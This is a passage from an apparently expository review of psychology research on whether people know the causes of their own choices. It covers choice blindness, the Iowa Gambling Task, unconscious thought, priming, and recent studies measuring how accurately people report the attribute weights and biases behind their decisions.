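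This may well describe some shoppers, but it can't explain every choice. If everyone had followed the rule strictly, everyone would have chosen the rightmost pair, and 60% did not. Even a shopper who did follow it thought she had found the best stockings, when in fact her rule broke ties in favour of whatever came last. She knew which factor she was weighing, but perhaps not the rule she was applying to it. Newell and Shanks would reply, correctly, that nobody asked her about the rule.

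Position may also affect choices in other ways. Nakajima and colleagues describe an experiment in which students wore a blood-pressure cuff on one arm, which led them to take goods from shelves with the other hand. Those using their right hand took 62% of the items from the rightmost row, while those using their left took 63% from the leftmost. In some other studies people preferred the middle. *The role of the position effect in theory and simulation* (Kuehberger, Kogler and colleagues, 2006) reports a preference for the rightmost item only in one particular spatial arrangement, and people could predict this preference if they had enough help imagining the situation. So the influence of position is sometimes easier to guess than Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with shoppers suggested.

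*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper about the stocking study, argues that critics of introspection confuse a mental process with its causes, when only the process is the proper object of introspection. On this view, a shopper can observe herself comparing the stockings even if she doesn't notice what set off or steered the comparison. The paper adds that critics confuse introspection with reasoning about one's choice or thinking back on it. The interviewers did ask for reasons only after people had chosen.

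This is a fair defence of introspection, but it does not affect Spinoza's explanation, which concerns ignorance of *causes*. The stocking study gives some support to the idea that people are unaware of causes of their choices, but not to the idea that this makes them feel free, because Nisbett and Wilson did not measure how free anyone felt.

In a commentary on Newell and Shanks, one philosopher points out that the shoppers also had no good reason to prefer any of the pairs, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. Testing introspection this way is like testing colour vision in dim light. People might be very good at reporting their reasons when they have some. The philosopher concedes that this would be hard to test, because the experimenter would need to know a person's reason without relying on the person's report.

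### Choosing one face and explaining another

Swedish researchers Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individual people giving an explanation that could not be true. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter held up two cards, the participant pointed to one, and the experimenter slid it across the table. On some trials the participant then picked it up and explained the choice.

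Each participant saw 15 pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used a card trick. Each visible photograph had a copy of the other one hidden behind it. The experimenter laid the cards face down and slid the hidden one to the participant, covering the original with a sleeve. After about two seconds, the participant was looking at the face they had just rejected.

Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. In interviews afterwards, the researchers told them about the trick and let them pick out photographs that might have been switched. Even counting these later detections, the total was no more than 26%. People noticed more often when they could take as long as they liked to choose, but not when the two faces looked very different. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

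Most people then explained the choice they had not made. For example, one participant chose a blonde woman, received the photograph of a dark-haired one, and said he had chosen her for her dark hair. This is confabulation, which means sincerely giving a false explanation of one's own behaviour. Patients with surgically divided brains also confabulate, but these participants were healthy.

Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and certain as the others. They were also about as long and contained about as much laughter. People questioned their own motives more often after a switch, though only in 5% of explanations. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson and colleagues (2006) compared the words people used and again found very few differences.

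People did not invent all of their explanations after a switch. Some said they had chosen a woman because she smiled, while looking at a photograph of a woman who was not smiling. They seem to have remembered something about the original face without noticing that they were now looking at a different one.

People also often miss switches in choices that may matter more to them than choosing between photographs of strangers. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, secretly switched jams and teas that shoppers had just chosen by taste or smell. The shoppers then sampled their supposed choice again and explained it. They detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice Blindness in Financial Decision Making*, applied the method to financial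 choices. They note that many people in earlier experiments missed the switch even when researchers accounted for attention, involvement in the task and social pressure.

Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021) note in *People confabulate with high confidence* that other researchers have found the effect with political preferences and moral judgments. People hold such views for longer than a preference between two photographs, so it is more surprising that they would defend the opposite answer. Defending it may be easier than it sounds, though, since someone who sees merit in both sides of a moral question could sincerely argue for either.

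### What choice blindness shows

Choice blindness shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, and may do so as confidently as they explain a real one. It does not directly show that they were unaware of what influenced them while they were choosing.

Suppose a patient ticks a box to ask for an afternoon appointment because she likes to sleep late. The receptionist later shows her a form with the morning box ticked and asks why she chose it. The patient has forgotten what she chose, so she assumes the form is right and says she must have wanted to get the appointment over with. Her explanation is false, but she did know why she was choosing the afternoon when she ticked the box.

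A participant holding the wrong photograph may be in the same position. He might have known that he liked the blonde woman's smile, forgotten it within seconds and then described what he liked about the face in front of him. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014) warn more generally, in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, that researchers who ask people about a decision afterwards may miss things that people were conscious of at the time and have since forgotten.

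Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical possibility. If true and false explanations look alike, people may construct both in the same way, and even their explanations of real choices may be confabulations. The similarity makes this worth considering, but it is weak evidence. Two honest witnesses may give equally detailed and confident accounts even if one remembers the event correctly and the other has confused it with another event.

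The experiment shows that people overrate their ability to notice a switched photograph. Of the participants who had missed every switch, 84% said they would have noticed one in an experiment like this. This gives some support to Nichols and others who explain the belief in free will by people's trust in introspection. But people could be overconfident about noticing a changed photograph without being overconfident about noticing what caused their choice.

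Rebouillat and colleagues studied when people accept a false account of what they chose. Thirty people watched a face and a spiral superimposed on a screen and chose one to concentrate on. The images faded in and out in alternation, and a computer used scalp recordings to infer which one the person was attending to. The screen then showed the image the computer had identified on 75% of trials and the other image on the rest. On half of the trials, participants reported which image they had chosen and how confident they were. They knew the screen might show the wrong image.

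Participants still sometimes accepted the wrong image as their choice, and they were more confident when they did so than when they correctly contradicted the screen. These errors happened mostly when the brain signal that distinguished the two images was weak and variable. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine internal evidence with external cues, and tend to follow the external cues when the internal evidence is unreliable.

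The computer was right only about 78% of the time in practice trials where the researchers knew the answer. If it misread someone's attention on a trial with deceptive feedback, the supposedly wrong image was the one she had really chosen. She would have been right to accept it with confidence, but the researchers would have counted her answer as a confabulation. Such misreadings are most likely when the signal is weak, which is also when the confident errors occurred, so they could explain at least part of the result.

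The participants also reported only *what* they had chosen, and nobody asked them why. If the result holds, it suggests that people rely on outside cues when they remember their choice only faintly, much as the patient trusted the form. It provides little evidence about whether they knew what was influencing them as they chose. To test that, an experimenter has to introduce the hidden influence before the choice, as a magician does when steering someone towards a particular card.

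## Tests of whether decisions can be made without awareness

An experimenter who plants an influence before a choice still has to find out whether the chooser was aware of it. Usually she asks, and people can fail to report an influence for reasons other than ignorance. They may have forgotten it, or the question may not bring it to mind. Newell and Shanks argue that poor questions have made decisions look much less conscious than they are. They think a test of awareness should be:

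- reliable, so that the answers do not depend on irrelevant things, such as a wish to please the experimenter
- relevant, so that it asks about information the person actually used
- immediate, so that she answers while choosing or as soon as possible afterwards
- sensitive, so that she has a good chance of retrieving what she knows, for instance because she can see the same materials again

The journal printed their review with more than two dozen commentaries, many of them hostile. In one, the decision researcher Robin Hogarth says that he sometimes can't remember whether he has taken his morning pill. He would have known if someone had asked him just after he swallowed it, but a researcher who asked at noon might wrongly conclude that he had taken it unconsciously.

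Experimenters can also mistake conscious knowledge for unconscious knowledge by asking about the wrong thing. Suppose people study the letter strings MTV, MTTV and MTTTV, which all follow the rule of an M, one or more Ts and a V. One participant correctly judges that MTTTTV belongs with them but says she has no idea what the rule is. She may have accepted the new string because it looked like the old ones, and she would have said so if the experimenter had asked about that. Her answers therefore don't show that she learned the rule unconsciously. Newell and Shanks cite several studies in which such resemblance explains people's answers better than unconscious knowledge of a rule.

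Newell and Shanks also exclude remote causes. Their example is someone whose mother told him when he was a child that spinach is a good source of iron. He may have forgotten this, but he still believes spinach is healthy and orders it for that reason. They do not count the mother's remark as an unconscious influence on his order, because he can report the belief that led to it.

This makes sense if the aim is to detect hidden mental processes at the moment of choice. But Spinoza also meant remote causes, including whatever gave people their desires, and the man with the spinach has forgotten one such cause. So Newell and Shanks could be right about every experiment they review, and people could still be ignorant of many of the causes Spinoza had in mind.

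### Four decks of cards

In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player turns over 100 cards, taking each from any of four decks. Every card wins $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry a loss. The losses in the $100 decks are so large that those decks cost the player an average of $25 per card, while the $50 decks earn her an average of $25 per card.

Antoine Bechara and colleagues (1997) stopped the game after 20 cards, and then after every 10, to ask players what they knew and how they felt about it. At first, players said they had no idea what was going on. Later they had a hunch that some decks were better, and most could eventually say which. The researchers reported that players had begun to favour the good decks before they had even a hunch, and that their skin began to sweat slightly more before they chose from a bad deck. They proposed that such bodily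 reactions steer people away from bad choices before they know why.

The main result, a preference for the good decks before the hunch stage, was not statistically significant in the original study, and players in two later replications showed no such preference.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) ran the game again, using the original questions with one group and more detailed ones with another. Players in the second group rated each deck on a numerical scale and explained their ratings. They also estimated what they would win or lose over ten cards from each deck and named the deck they would pick if they had to stay with one for the rest of the game.

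Players asked the original questions reported a hunch after about 50 cards on average, as in 1997, when nobody reported one before card 30. Most players asked the detailed questions already knew something useful after 20 cards. At that point 80% gave their highest rating to a good deck, and 85% named a good deck as the one they would stay with, compared with about half if they had been guessing. A player who mildly prefers one deck may well say she has no idea what is going on, even if she can name the deck she would pick.

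The bodily reactions do not seem to come first either. In a study by Klemens Gutbrod and colleagues, players favoured the good decks from about card 40, but their skin responses did not distinguish good decks from bad until about card 80. Another study found a difference in skin responses at around card 30, earlier than the change in choices but still later than the first signs of awareness. When a different team altered the game so that the good decks had the large wins and losses, players sweated more before choosing from the good decks. Sweating may reflect how much is at stake on a card more than whether the deck is bad.

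Helen Steingroever and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers point out that in seven of eight data sets people did not learn to prefer the good decks. They mostly learned to avoid one bad deck, or came to prefer the two decks in which losses were rare, only one of which is good. Someone who names a good deck may therefore know only that its losses are rare. This casts doubt on Newell and Shanks's description of players as well informed, but it does not support Bechara either, since players who never learn which decks are good cannot have learned it unconsciously.

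### Choosing a car while solving anagrams

The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues proposed that people make complicated choices better if they stop consciously thinking about them. According to their unconscious thought theory, conscious thought can handle only a few pieces of information at once, whereas unconscious thought has no such limit and gives each piece its proper weight.

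In the standard experiment, people read about four imaginary cars, each with ten or more features such as mileage and trunk space. The features appear on a screen one at a time, usually in random order. Some participants then think about their choice for a few minutes without seeing the features again, while others solve anagrams. In 2006 Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported in *Science* that 60% of the people who solved anagrams chose the best car, compared with 25% of those who deliberated.

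The deliberators' 25% is the rate expected from random picking among four cars. So the difference might mean only that people deliberate badly from a jumbled memory. Showing that the anagrams helped would also require the distracted group to do better than people who chose as soon as the last feature disappeared, and few experiments have found both differences. John Payne and colleagues let some people deliberate for as long as they liked instead of for a fixed time, and these people did as well as the distracted ones. Many participants also seem to make up their minds while still reading, which would leave nothing for unconscious thought to decide during the anagrams. In one study by supporters of the theory, 60% did so.

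Another problem with the 2006 study was that cup holders counted as much as good fuel economy in determining which car was best. When Newell and colleagues asked people afterwards how much each feature mattered to them, most had chosen the car that their own ratings favoured, whether they had deliberated, solved anagrams or chosen at once. Dijksterhuis and colleagues objected that people can adjust such ratings to justify a choice they have already made. They pointed to a study in which Marius Usher and colleagues collected the ratings first, and almost 70% of distracted people chose the car that suited them best, against fewer than 30% of deliberators. That is a good answer to the objection about cup holders, but Usher's study had no group that chose immediately.

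Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) then tried to find the conditions under which distraction helps. Newell and Shanks describe the attempt in *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from their book *Open Minded* published in The MIT Press Reader. Some earlier work had suggested that the distracting task must not be too hard, so the experiment, which had almost 400 participants, gave some people difficult anagrams and others an easy word search. The researchers also varied how much time people had and how complex the decision was. On average, about 60% chose the best option, and it made no difference whether they had deliberated or been distracted. The researchers also combined the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found that the evidence for unconscious thought came from fairly small studies.

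By 2014, Dijksterhuis and colleagues had conceded that the effect was "far from robust" and that their early advice to leave decisions to the unconscious was naive. They agreed that researchers had probably published successes more readily than failures, but said this was true throughout psychology. They offered an expensive bottle of wine to anyone who could show them a phenomenon studied in more than 30 experiments without this publication bias.

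Damian and Sherman (2013), in *A process-dissociation examination of the cognitive processes underlying unconscious thought*, examined what people are doing when they supposedly think unconsciously. They gave students problems in which statistics and a vivid description or story could point to different answers. In one version of a problem, 80 of 100 soldiers are officers and 20 are privates, and a description of one soldier makes him sound like an officer. Because the numbers and the description agree, a student can get the answer right by following either. In the other version, only 20 are officers, and the description points to the wrong answer.

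Let *R* be the probability that a student follows the numbers, and *I* the probability that she goes by the description when she does not follow the numbers. Then

correct answers when the two agree = *R* + *I*(1 − *R*)

wrong answers when they conflict = *I*(1 − *R*)

Subtracting the rate of wrong answers on the second kind of problem from the rate of right answers on the first gives *R*. If students are right on 90% of the first kind and wrong on 30% of the second, *R* is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and *I* is 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.75.

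Students who had four minutes to deliberate followed the numbers more than students who spent that time on a demanding memory task. But the two groups did not differ in how much they relied on the description, and a second experiment showed the same pattern. Distraction apparently reduced analytical thinking without increasing intuitive thinking. The evidence is limited. The first experiment had only 82 students, and both groups saw each problem again before answering, so the distracted students could have done all their thinking then.

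None of these experiments shows people deciding without knowing it. All the participants knew they had to pick a car and had read about every feature. Even if distraction had helped, researchers would still have needed to show that people could not report how they weighed those features.

### Words about old age

In priming research, experimenters show people a word, image or object and test whether it affects what they do next. John Bargh and colleagues (1996) asked people to unscramble sentences, some of which contained words related to old age. People who had seen those words then walked more slowly down a corridor. They had read the words consciously, but the researchers claimed that they did not know the words had affected them. In a follow-up, only 1 of 19 people showed any awareness of a connection between the words and old people.

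Newell and Shanks find this follow-up hard to interpret. It combined one relevant question, whether people had noticed a link with age, with several irrelevant ones, such as whether they had doubted the study's stated purpose. Bargh and colleagues also did not report whether people who had seen the words answered differently from people who had not.

Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012) used a more sensitive question. They showed people pictures of an athletic person, an Arabic person, a handicapped person and an elderly person, and asked them to choose which one matched the theme of the experiment. People who had read the words about old age chose the elderly person significantly more often than people who had not, so some of them had probably noticed the theme. But a person could notice that many of the words concerned old age without realizing that they had made her walk more slowly. The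 words may also have had no such effect, since Doyen and colleagues failed to replicate the slower walking, as did at least two other teams.

Other famous results are also in doubt. One study reported that people were more likely to take an antiseptic wipe after recalling something unethical they had done, but another team tried to repeat this work four times and failed. In another study, people wearing a heavy backpack judged a hill to be steeper, but Frank Durgin and colleagues found evidence that such people had guessed what the experimenter expected and gone along with it.

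Defenders reply that a few failures do not outweigh a large literature. Dijksterhuis and colleagues note that well over a hundred papers report priming effects on behaviour. In 2023 Dai and colleagues combined about 350 studies in a meta-analysis called *Priming Behavior* and found a moderate average effect, of about 0.37 standard deviations, which remained after they corrected for selective publication. What people have just read therefore probably does sometimes affect what they do. But such corrections cannot fully remove bias from a literature in which many studies were small, and an average over very different experiments does not make any one of them, such as the walking study, more believable. The average also does not show that participants were unaware of being influenced.

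Eric Uhlmann cites studies in which priming effects shrank or reversed once people suspected an influence. He infers that the effects must be unconscious when they do occur. If he is right, the case for unawareness does not depend on people's failure to report an influence. Newell and Shanks answer that becoming *more* aware of a prime could change how people respond to it, even if they had been slightly aware of it all along.

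### Primes that nobody sees

The claim that people are unaware of a prime is easier to test if they cannot see it. In subliminal priming, the experimenter flashes a word or picture for a few hundredths of a second or less, usually covers it with another image, and then checks whether people can identify it better than by guessing.

Even this check is difficult, partly because people may stop trying if every trial seems hopeless. When Michael Pratte and Jeffrey Rouder mixed in some easier trials to keep people motivated, people correctly identified 60% of the difficult primes, up from 54%. It also takes a lot of data to show that people are only guessing. In another of the commentaries, Matthew Finkbeiner and Max Coltheart imagine an experiment with 21 participants who can identify a prime 52% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The experimenter would need about 570 trials to be reasonably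 sure of not mistaking this for guessing, and about 2,300 if the true figure were 51%.

They think researchers can solve these problems. Finkbeiner showed participants the word "dog" or "may" very briefly in red or green and asked them to identify both the word and the colour. Participants got the colour right more than 90% of the time, so they were evidently still trying, but their answers about the word were no better than guesses. The unseen words still affected their responses to later words. Newell and Shanks accept that this study and some similar ones appear convincing, though the effects are on very simple responses and have mostly been measured over a few hundredths of a second.

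In *Unconscious manipulation of free choice in humans* (2006), Kiesel and colleagues let people choose freely between two responses after an unseen prime that corresponded to one of them. People chose the primed response on up to 60% of trials. If they would otherwise have chosen each response half the time, the prime changed at most about 10 choices in every 100. People also took longer to respond when they went against the prime, so it had some effect on those trials too. At least two other teams have found that unseen primes can influence free choices, so this result has held up better than the claims about walking speed or choosing cars.

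Even so, the prime's influence is small, and people have almost no reason to prefer either key, so the prime does not have to overcome a preference. The effect might be much smaller if they were choosing a job or even a sandwich, where they would have preferences.

According to Kiesel and colleagues, people experience these choices as free. Spinoza would have expected that, since the participants do not know about the prime. But they would presumably also feel free to press either key without a prime.

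### Did people know, or did they find out when asked?

A strict test of awareness may overestimate what people know. Ogilvie and Carruthers accept that the players in Maia and McClelland's experiment could say which decks were good, but they doubt that this knowledge guided the players' choices. A player may have avoided a deck only because she felt uneasy about it. When the experimenter asked her to rate the deck, she could have used the same feeling and roughly estimated her losses from memory. Her answer would be correct, but she would have formed it only because she was asked.

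They support this with evidence from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for emotion. Some of these patients know which decks are bad but keep choosing from them. This suggests that knowledge is not enough to produce good choices, and that people also need a feeling to act on. It does not show that healthy players lack conscious knowledge, or that they are unaware of the feeling.

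Ian McLaren and colleagues warn that asking players to rate the decks every few minutes during the game may make them think about the decks more carefully than they otherwise would. The questions would then create the awareness they are supposed to measure. But if the experimenter waits until the end to ask, players may have forgotten what they knew.

Newell and Shanks concede that people may decide first and then construct some of the knowledge they report, and that it is hard to show that knowledge someone had while choosing affected the choice. They suggest testing whether people's reports predict their choices better than their bodily reactions do. They think Gutbrod's results suggest that the reports would be the better predictor, but they call for more research.

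McLaren and colleagues also describe a result that depends less on what people fail to say. Participants learned by trial and error to press one key for some green squares and another key for green squares that differed slightly in brightness or hue. They then saw squares that differed much more. Participants who could say what distinguished the squares did better as the differences became more extreme, while those who could not did best with squares a little beyond the ones they had trained on and then got worse, as pigeons do in similar experiments. This difference would be hard to explain if both groups were consciously using the same information. Newell and Shanks call such findings impressive evidence for unconscious influences, but would like to see the experiment repeated with questions during the task.

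The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Evans complains that Newell and Shanks treat every decision as conscious until someone proves otherwise beyond reasonable doubt. If decisions were instead presumed unconscious, the same evidence would leave much of conscious decision-making unproven. Newell and Shanks reply that people's conscious beliefs plainly affect what they do. For example, someone who learns that a light switch is disconnected stops pressing it. They see no equally clear case of behaviour caused by a state the person cannot report. The light switch is a good example of conscious causation, but it does not show that the belief was the only cause.

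### Unconscious steps and unconscious decisions

Much of this disagreement comes from treating a decision as a single event that is either conscious or not. Newell and Shanks distinguish five things a person might be unaware of. A doctor, for example, might not notice a symptom, or might notice it without realising that it predicts a disease. She might not know how much weight she gives the symptom in her diagnosis, or might never learn whether the diagnosis was right. Finally, she might not realise that she has made a judgment at all.

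Only the last of these comes close to a whole decision made unconsciously. Newell and Shanks's example is a lawyer who rejects a potential juror because he has unconsciously judged her to be racially biased. But he still knows he is rejecting her. The people who chose cards and cars, or pressed one of two keys, also knew what their options were and that they were choosing.

In their commentary, Roy Baumeister, Kathleen Vohs and E. J. Masicampo criticise researchers who call an outcome unconscious after showing only that one step towards it was. They suspect that conscious thought never produces behaviour by itself, and that unconscious processes rarely do. This fits the evidence better than the view that decisions are entirely conscious or entirely unconscious. An unseen prime can slightly favour one response, and a player can come to dislike a deck without adding up her losses, but nobody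 has shown that people can unconsciously compare four cars while solving anagrams.

People can also be unaware of a cause of their decision even when no step in the decision is hidden from them. Hogarth imagines an experiment in which couples on blind dates eat in a brightly or dimly lit restaurant, and more of the couples in the dim restaurant decide to meet again. Each couple can see the lighting, talk the decision over, and give honest reasons for it, such as how easy the conversation was. But they have eaten under only one kind of light, so they have nothing to compare it with and will almost certainly say that it made no difference.

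## Studies that measure how well people know their own choice process

The experiments with stockings and swinging cords show that people can be wrong about what influenced them, but they don't show how much people usually know. To find that out, a researcher has to measure what people actually did and compare it with what they think they did.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied decisions in which a person weighs several features, like the shopper's in the bookshop. They used each person's choices to estimate the weights and rule that person had followed, then compared these estimates with the weights and rule the person reported.

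### A hundred choices between homes

In two studies, participants made 100 choices, each between two imaginary rental homes. A table described both homes on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and the amount of traffic nearby, and participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing. Everyone saw the same pairs in one study, while each person saw a different set in the other. In a third study, people chose between real movies, described by qualities such as plot and dialogue, and at the end had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

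Suppose a renter considers only three attributes, each scored from 0 to 1. If homes range from 1,000 to 3,000 square feet, a 2,000-square-foot home scores 0.5 for size. Her weight for traffic is negative because traffic counts against a home.

| Attribute | Her weight | Home A | Home B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Kitchen | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Traffic | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If she multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, she prefers Home A:

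A = (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.2) − (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.34

B = (0.8 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.9) − (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.27

Morris and colleagues also considered three shortcuts:

- She might look at a single attribute. If it is size, she picks A.
- She might give equal weight to every attribute she considers. A then scores 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.4 and B scores 0.3 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.6, so she picks B.
- She might ignore the size of the differences and note only which home has more of each attribute. A then gets 0.8 for being larger, while B gets 0.3 for its kitchen and −0.4 for its traffic, so she picks A.

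Some of these shortcuts can be combined, which makes six possible rules including the full weighted sum. A single choice reveals little about which one she used, but over 100 choices the rules disagree often enough to tell them apart. The models also allow for inconsistency. The probability that she picks A is

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*V*ₐ − *V*ᵦ)))

where *V*ₐ and *V*ᵦ are the totals for the two homes and *k* is larger for more consistent people. If *k* is 10, the gap of 0.07 between 0.34 and 0.27 means that she picks A about 67% of the time. When the researchers tried the method on simulated choosers whose rules they knew, it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

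After their last choice, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read a description of each shortcut and said how well it matched what they had done.

### How accurate the reports were

Suppose the renter's reported weights compare with her fitted ones like this:

| Attribute | Fitted weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Kitchen | 0.3 | 0.6 |
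| Traffic | −0.4 | −0.3 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.80, even though she is wrong about which attribute mattered most. Much of the agreement comes from her knowing that traffic counts against a home, which almost anyone could guess.

The average correlation in the first study was also 0.80. The results of all three studies were:

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Movies |
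|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Named the whole rule correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Real participants' reported weights were off by an average of 0.13, 0.12 and 0.21 in the three studies, less than the imaginary renter's 0.27. Participants also knew something about how their most important attributes compared. When Morris and colleagues looked only at the three attributes that each person had weighted most heavily, the average correlations were 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42.

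The task was easy for about half of the people choosing homes, because they used only one attribute and could score a perfect 1.0 by naming it. Most of them could name it. Only 15% of those choosing movies used a single attribute, which may partly explain their lower average. But the correlations fell only slightly when the researchers left out everyone who used only one attribute.

People knew less about their rules than about their weights. Between 35% and 47% correctly said which shortcuts they had and had not used, compared with one in six if they had picked a rule at random. Random picking is a weak comparison, because some rules were much more common than others. The full weighted sum best described about 40% of participants across the studies, so if everyone had claimed to use it, about as many would have been right. People who had used a shortcut were about twice as likely to report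 it as people who hadn't, which is better evidence that they knew something about their rules.

Accuracy also varied widely, from near perfect to worse than chance. Participants took many other tests, including a reasoning test and questionnaires about how much insight they had into themselves, but none reliably predicted who would be accurate. People who feel they know themselves well may therefore not know their own choices any better than others do.

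### Why earlier studies found less

Morris and colleagues described the experiments with homes to 147 decision scientists who had not heard of them, and asked the scientists to forecast the results. The average forecast for the correlation was 0.44. Only three people forecast 0.80, and nobody went higher. Senior faculty were furthest off, at 0.32. But the experts were almost exactly right about the rules, forecasting that 36% of people would name theirs correctly.

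Their low forecasts for the weights fit the earlier research, most of which had found less accuracy. Morris and colleagues think it did so mainly because researchers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone used the full weighted sum. For example, a renter might choose purely by size from a set of homes in which the larger ones happen to have better kitchens. A weighted-sum model of her choices may give some weight to the kitchens. If she then truthfully says that she looked only at size, the researcher will count her as partly mistaken. Many earlier studies also used small groups of undergraduates, whose choices had no consequences.

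In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) asked participants to make only 14 choices, each among three homes described on six attributes. They worried that making more than 100 choices in a row tires people and pushes them towards relying on one attribute. Participants then divided 100% among the attributes according to how much they thought each had counted. For the 239 people who completed both sessions of the first study, these stated weights correlated at about 0.54 with the weights inferred from their choices.

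This figure is lower than those for homes in the longer task, but it measures something different. Morris and colleagues compared the attributes within each person. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on each attribute, to see whether those who gave the mortgage more weight than others did also reported giving it more weight. Someone can do well on the first measure by knowing what matters to nearly everybody, but that will not help on the second.

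Fourteen choices also give a noisy estimate of a person's weights. When participants repeated the task a day or two later with new homes, the weights estimated from their choices correlated at only 0.47 with those from the first session, partly because people did not apply their preferences consistently. Better evidence of self-knowledge comes from using the weights people stated in the first session to predict their choices in the second. These predictions were correct 82% of the time, compared with 84% for weights estimated from first-session choices and a third for guessing. Rough weights often predict choices well, so the stated weights were not necessarily exact.

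### Could an outsider have known as much?

Morris and colleagues also compared people's reports with observers' guesses, as Nisbett and Wilson had, but gave their observers much more information. Each observer followed one participant through all 100 choices, clicking on the option the participant had picked, and then answered the same questions about that person. Only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

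The observers still did worse. Their average correlation was about 0.63 for homes, compared with 0.80 for the people who had chosen, and 0.32 for movies, compared with 0.57. They were also less likely to identify the whole rule. So the observers could work out a good deal about the choice process, particularly for homes, but the people who made the choices knew more.

People could have this extra knowledge without introspection. A woman from Manhattan might reason that she is used to small apartments, so size probably didn't matter much to her. An observer who knew nothing about her couldn't infer this. Morris and colleagues checked for such private theories in two ways. People with more experience of choosing homes or movies should have better theories about themselves, but they were no more accurate. Observers should also be more accurate when they resemble the person they are judging,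 but demographic similarity made almost no difference.

These checks make the explanation less likely but don't rule it out, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. Two people of the same age, race and gender may have very different tastes. A harder test would use each participant's spouse or close friend as the observer. For Spinoza's explanation, though, it doesn't matter whether people observe a cause or correctly infer it.

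### Biases that people can report

People might know much less about influences they would not endorse than about sensible reasons for choosing a home or a movie. Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* with 11 well-known biases and 727 people. The biases included anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it, and the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. Participants did a task designed to produce each bias and then reported whether and how it had influenced them.

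Across the tasks, the correlation between reported and actual influence was 0.3 to 0.45, so reports accounted for roughly 9% to 20% of the variation in how strongly the biases affected people. That is far from full awareness, but the correlation would have been around zero if people had no idea how much the biases affected them, and many individuals were almost perfectly accurate.

This seems to conflict with research on the bias blind spot, people's tendency to think they are less biased than others. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) replicated it in three experiments with 969 people in total. One explanation is that people rely more on introspection when they judge themselves. Someone who looks inward and finds no bias may conclude that she has none. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins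 and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation and two others.

But both findings can be true. Suppose an anchor shifts three people's estimates by 10, 20 and 30, and they say it shifted them by 1, 2 and 3. Their reports correlate perfectly with the real effects, yet all three greatly underestimate the bias. People may have some idea of when a bias affects them more and still think it hardly affects them.

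Some people can even detect biases in what they see. In *Introspecting visual biases*, Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips (2026) briefly showed people between 11 and 100 dots and asked how many there were. People guessed too low, and when asked which way they had erred, they correctly said they had underestimated. They could have known this from a general belief that people undercount crowds. But such a belief would not as easily explain the results of two other experiments, in which people judged a circle surrounded by other circles or said where a moving fish had disappeared. Their answers about how they had erred varied with their actual errors from trial to trial.

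### Following sources known to be useless

In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?* (Ota, Ciston and colleagues, 2026), people reported being swayed by information they had been told to regard as worthless. They had to guess whether the correct colour was red or blue. Before each guess they saw six squares, each red or blue and labelled with the probability that its colour was right. In one version the labels were 65%, 55% and 50%. The instructions compared a 50% square to a coin flip.

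The evidence from a square with reliability *r* is ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)). This is 0.62 for a 65% square, 0.20 for a 55% square and zero for a 50% square. One 65% square should therefore slightly outweigh three 55% squares, and people should ignore the 50% squares. But they were more likely to choose a colour when more of the 50% squares showed it. A model of their choices suggested that they treated these squares as about 60% reliable.

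In two of the experiments, with 32 people each, participants also rated how the useless squares had influenced the choice they had just made. They reported more influence when more of these squares had matched their choice. Ota and colleagues take this as evidence that people were aware of their own bias.

The rating scale makes this less certain. It ran from "I responded opposite to the colour the squares indicated" to "I responded according to the colour the squares indicated". A participant who chose blue and remembered three blue 50% squares could report that she had responded according to them, even if she didn't know whether they had affected her. Ota and colleagues also modelled influence as the difference a source made to the probability of the choice. If someone would choose blue 90% of the time with a source and 60% of the time without it, the source's influence is 30 percentage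 points. This model predicted most of the ratings well but did not fully account for the positive ratings of the useless squares, as one would expect if people were partly reporting that the squares' colour matched their choice.

However, people did more than count matching squares, since each additional 65% square raised their ratings more than an additional 50% square did. Ota and colleagues suggest that people may also have used the useless 50% squares deliberately. Someone who can't decide between red and blue might reasonably use those squares like a coin toss, and she would then know that she had done so.

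### Processes that go unnoticed because attention is elsewhere

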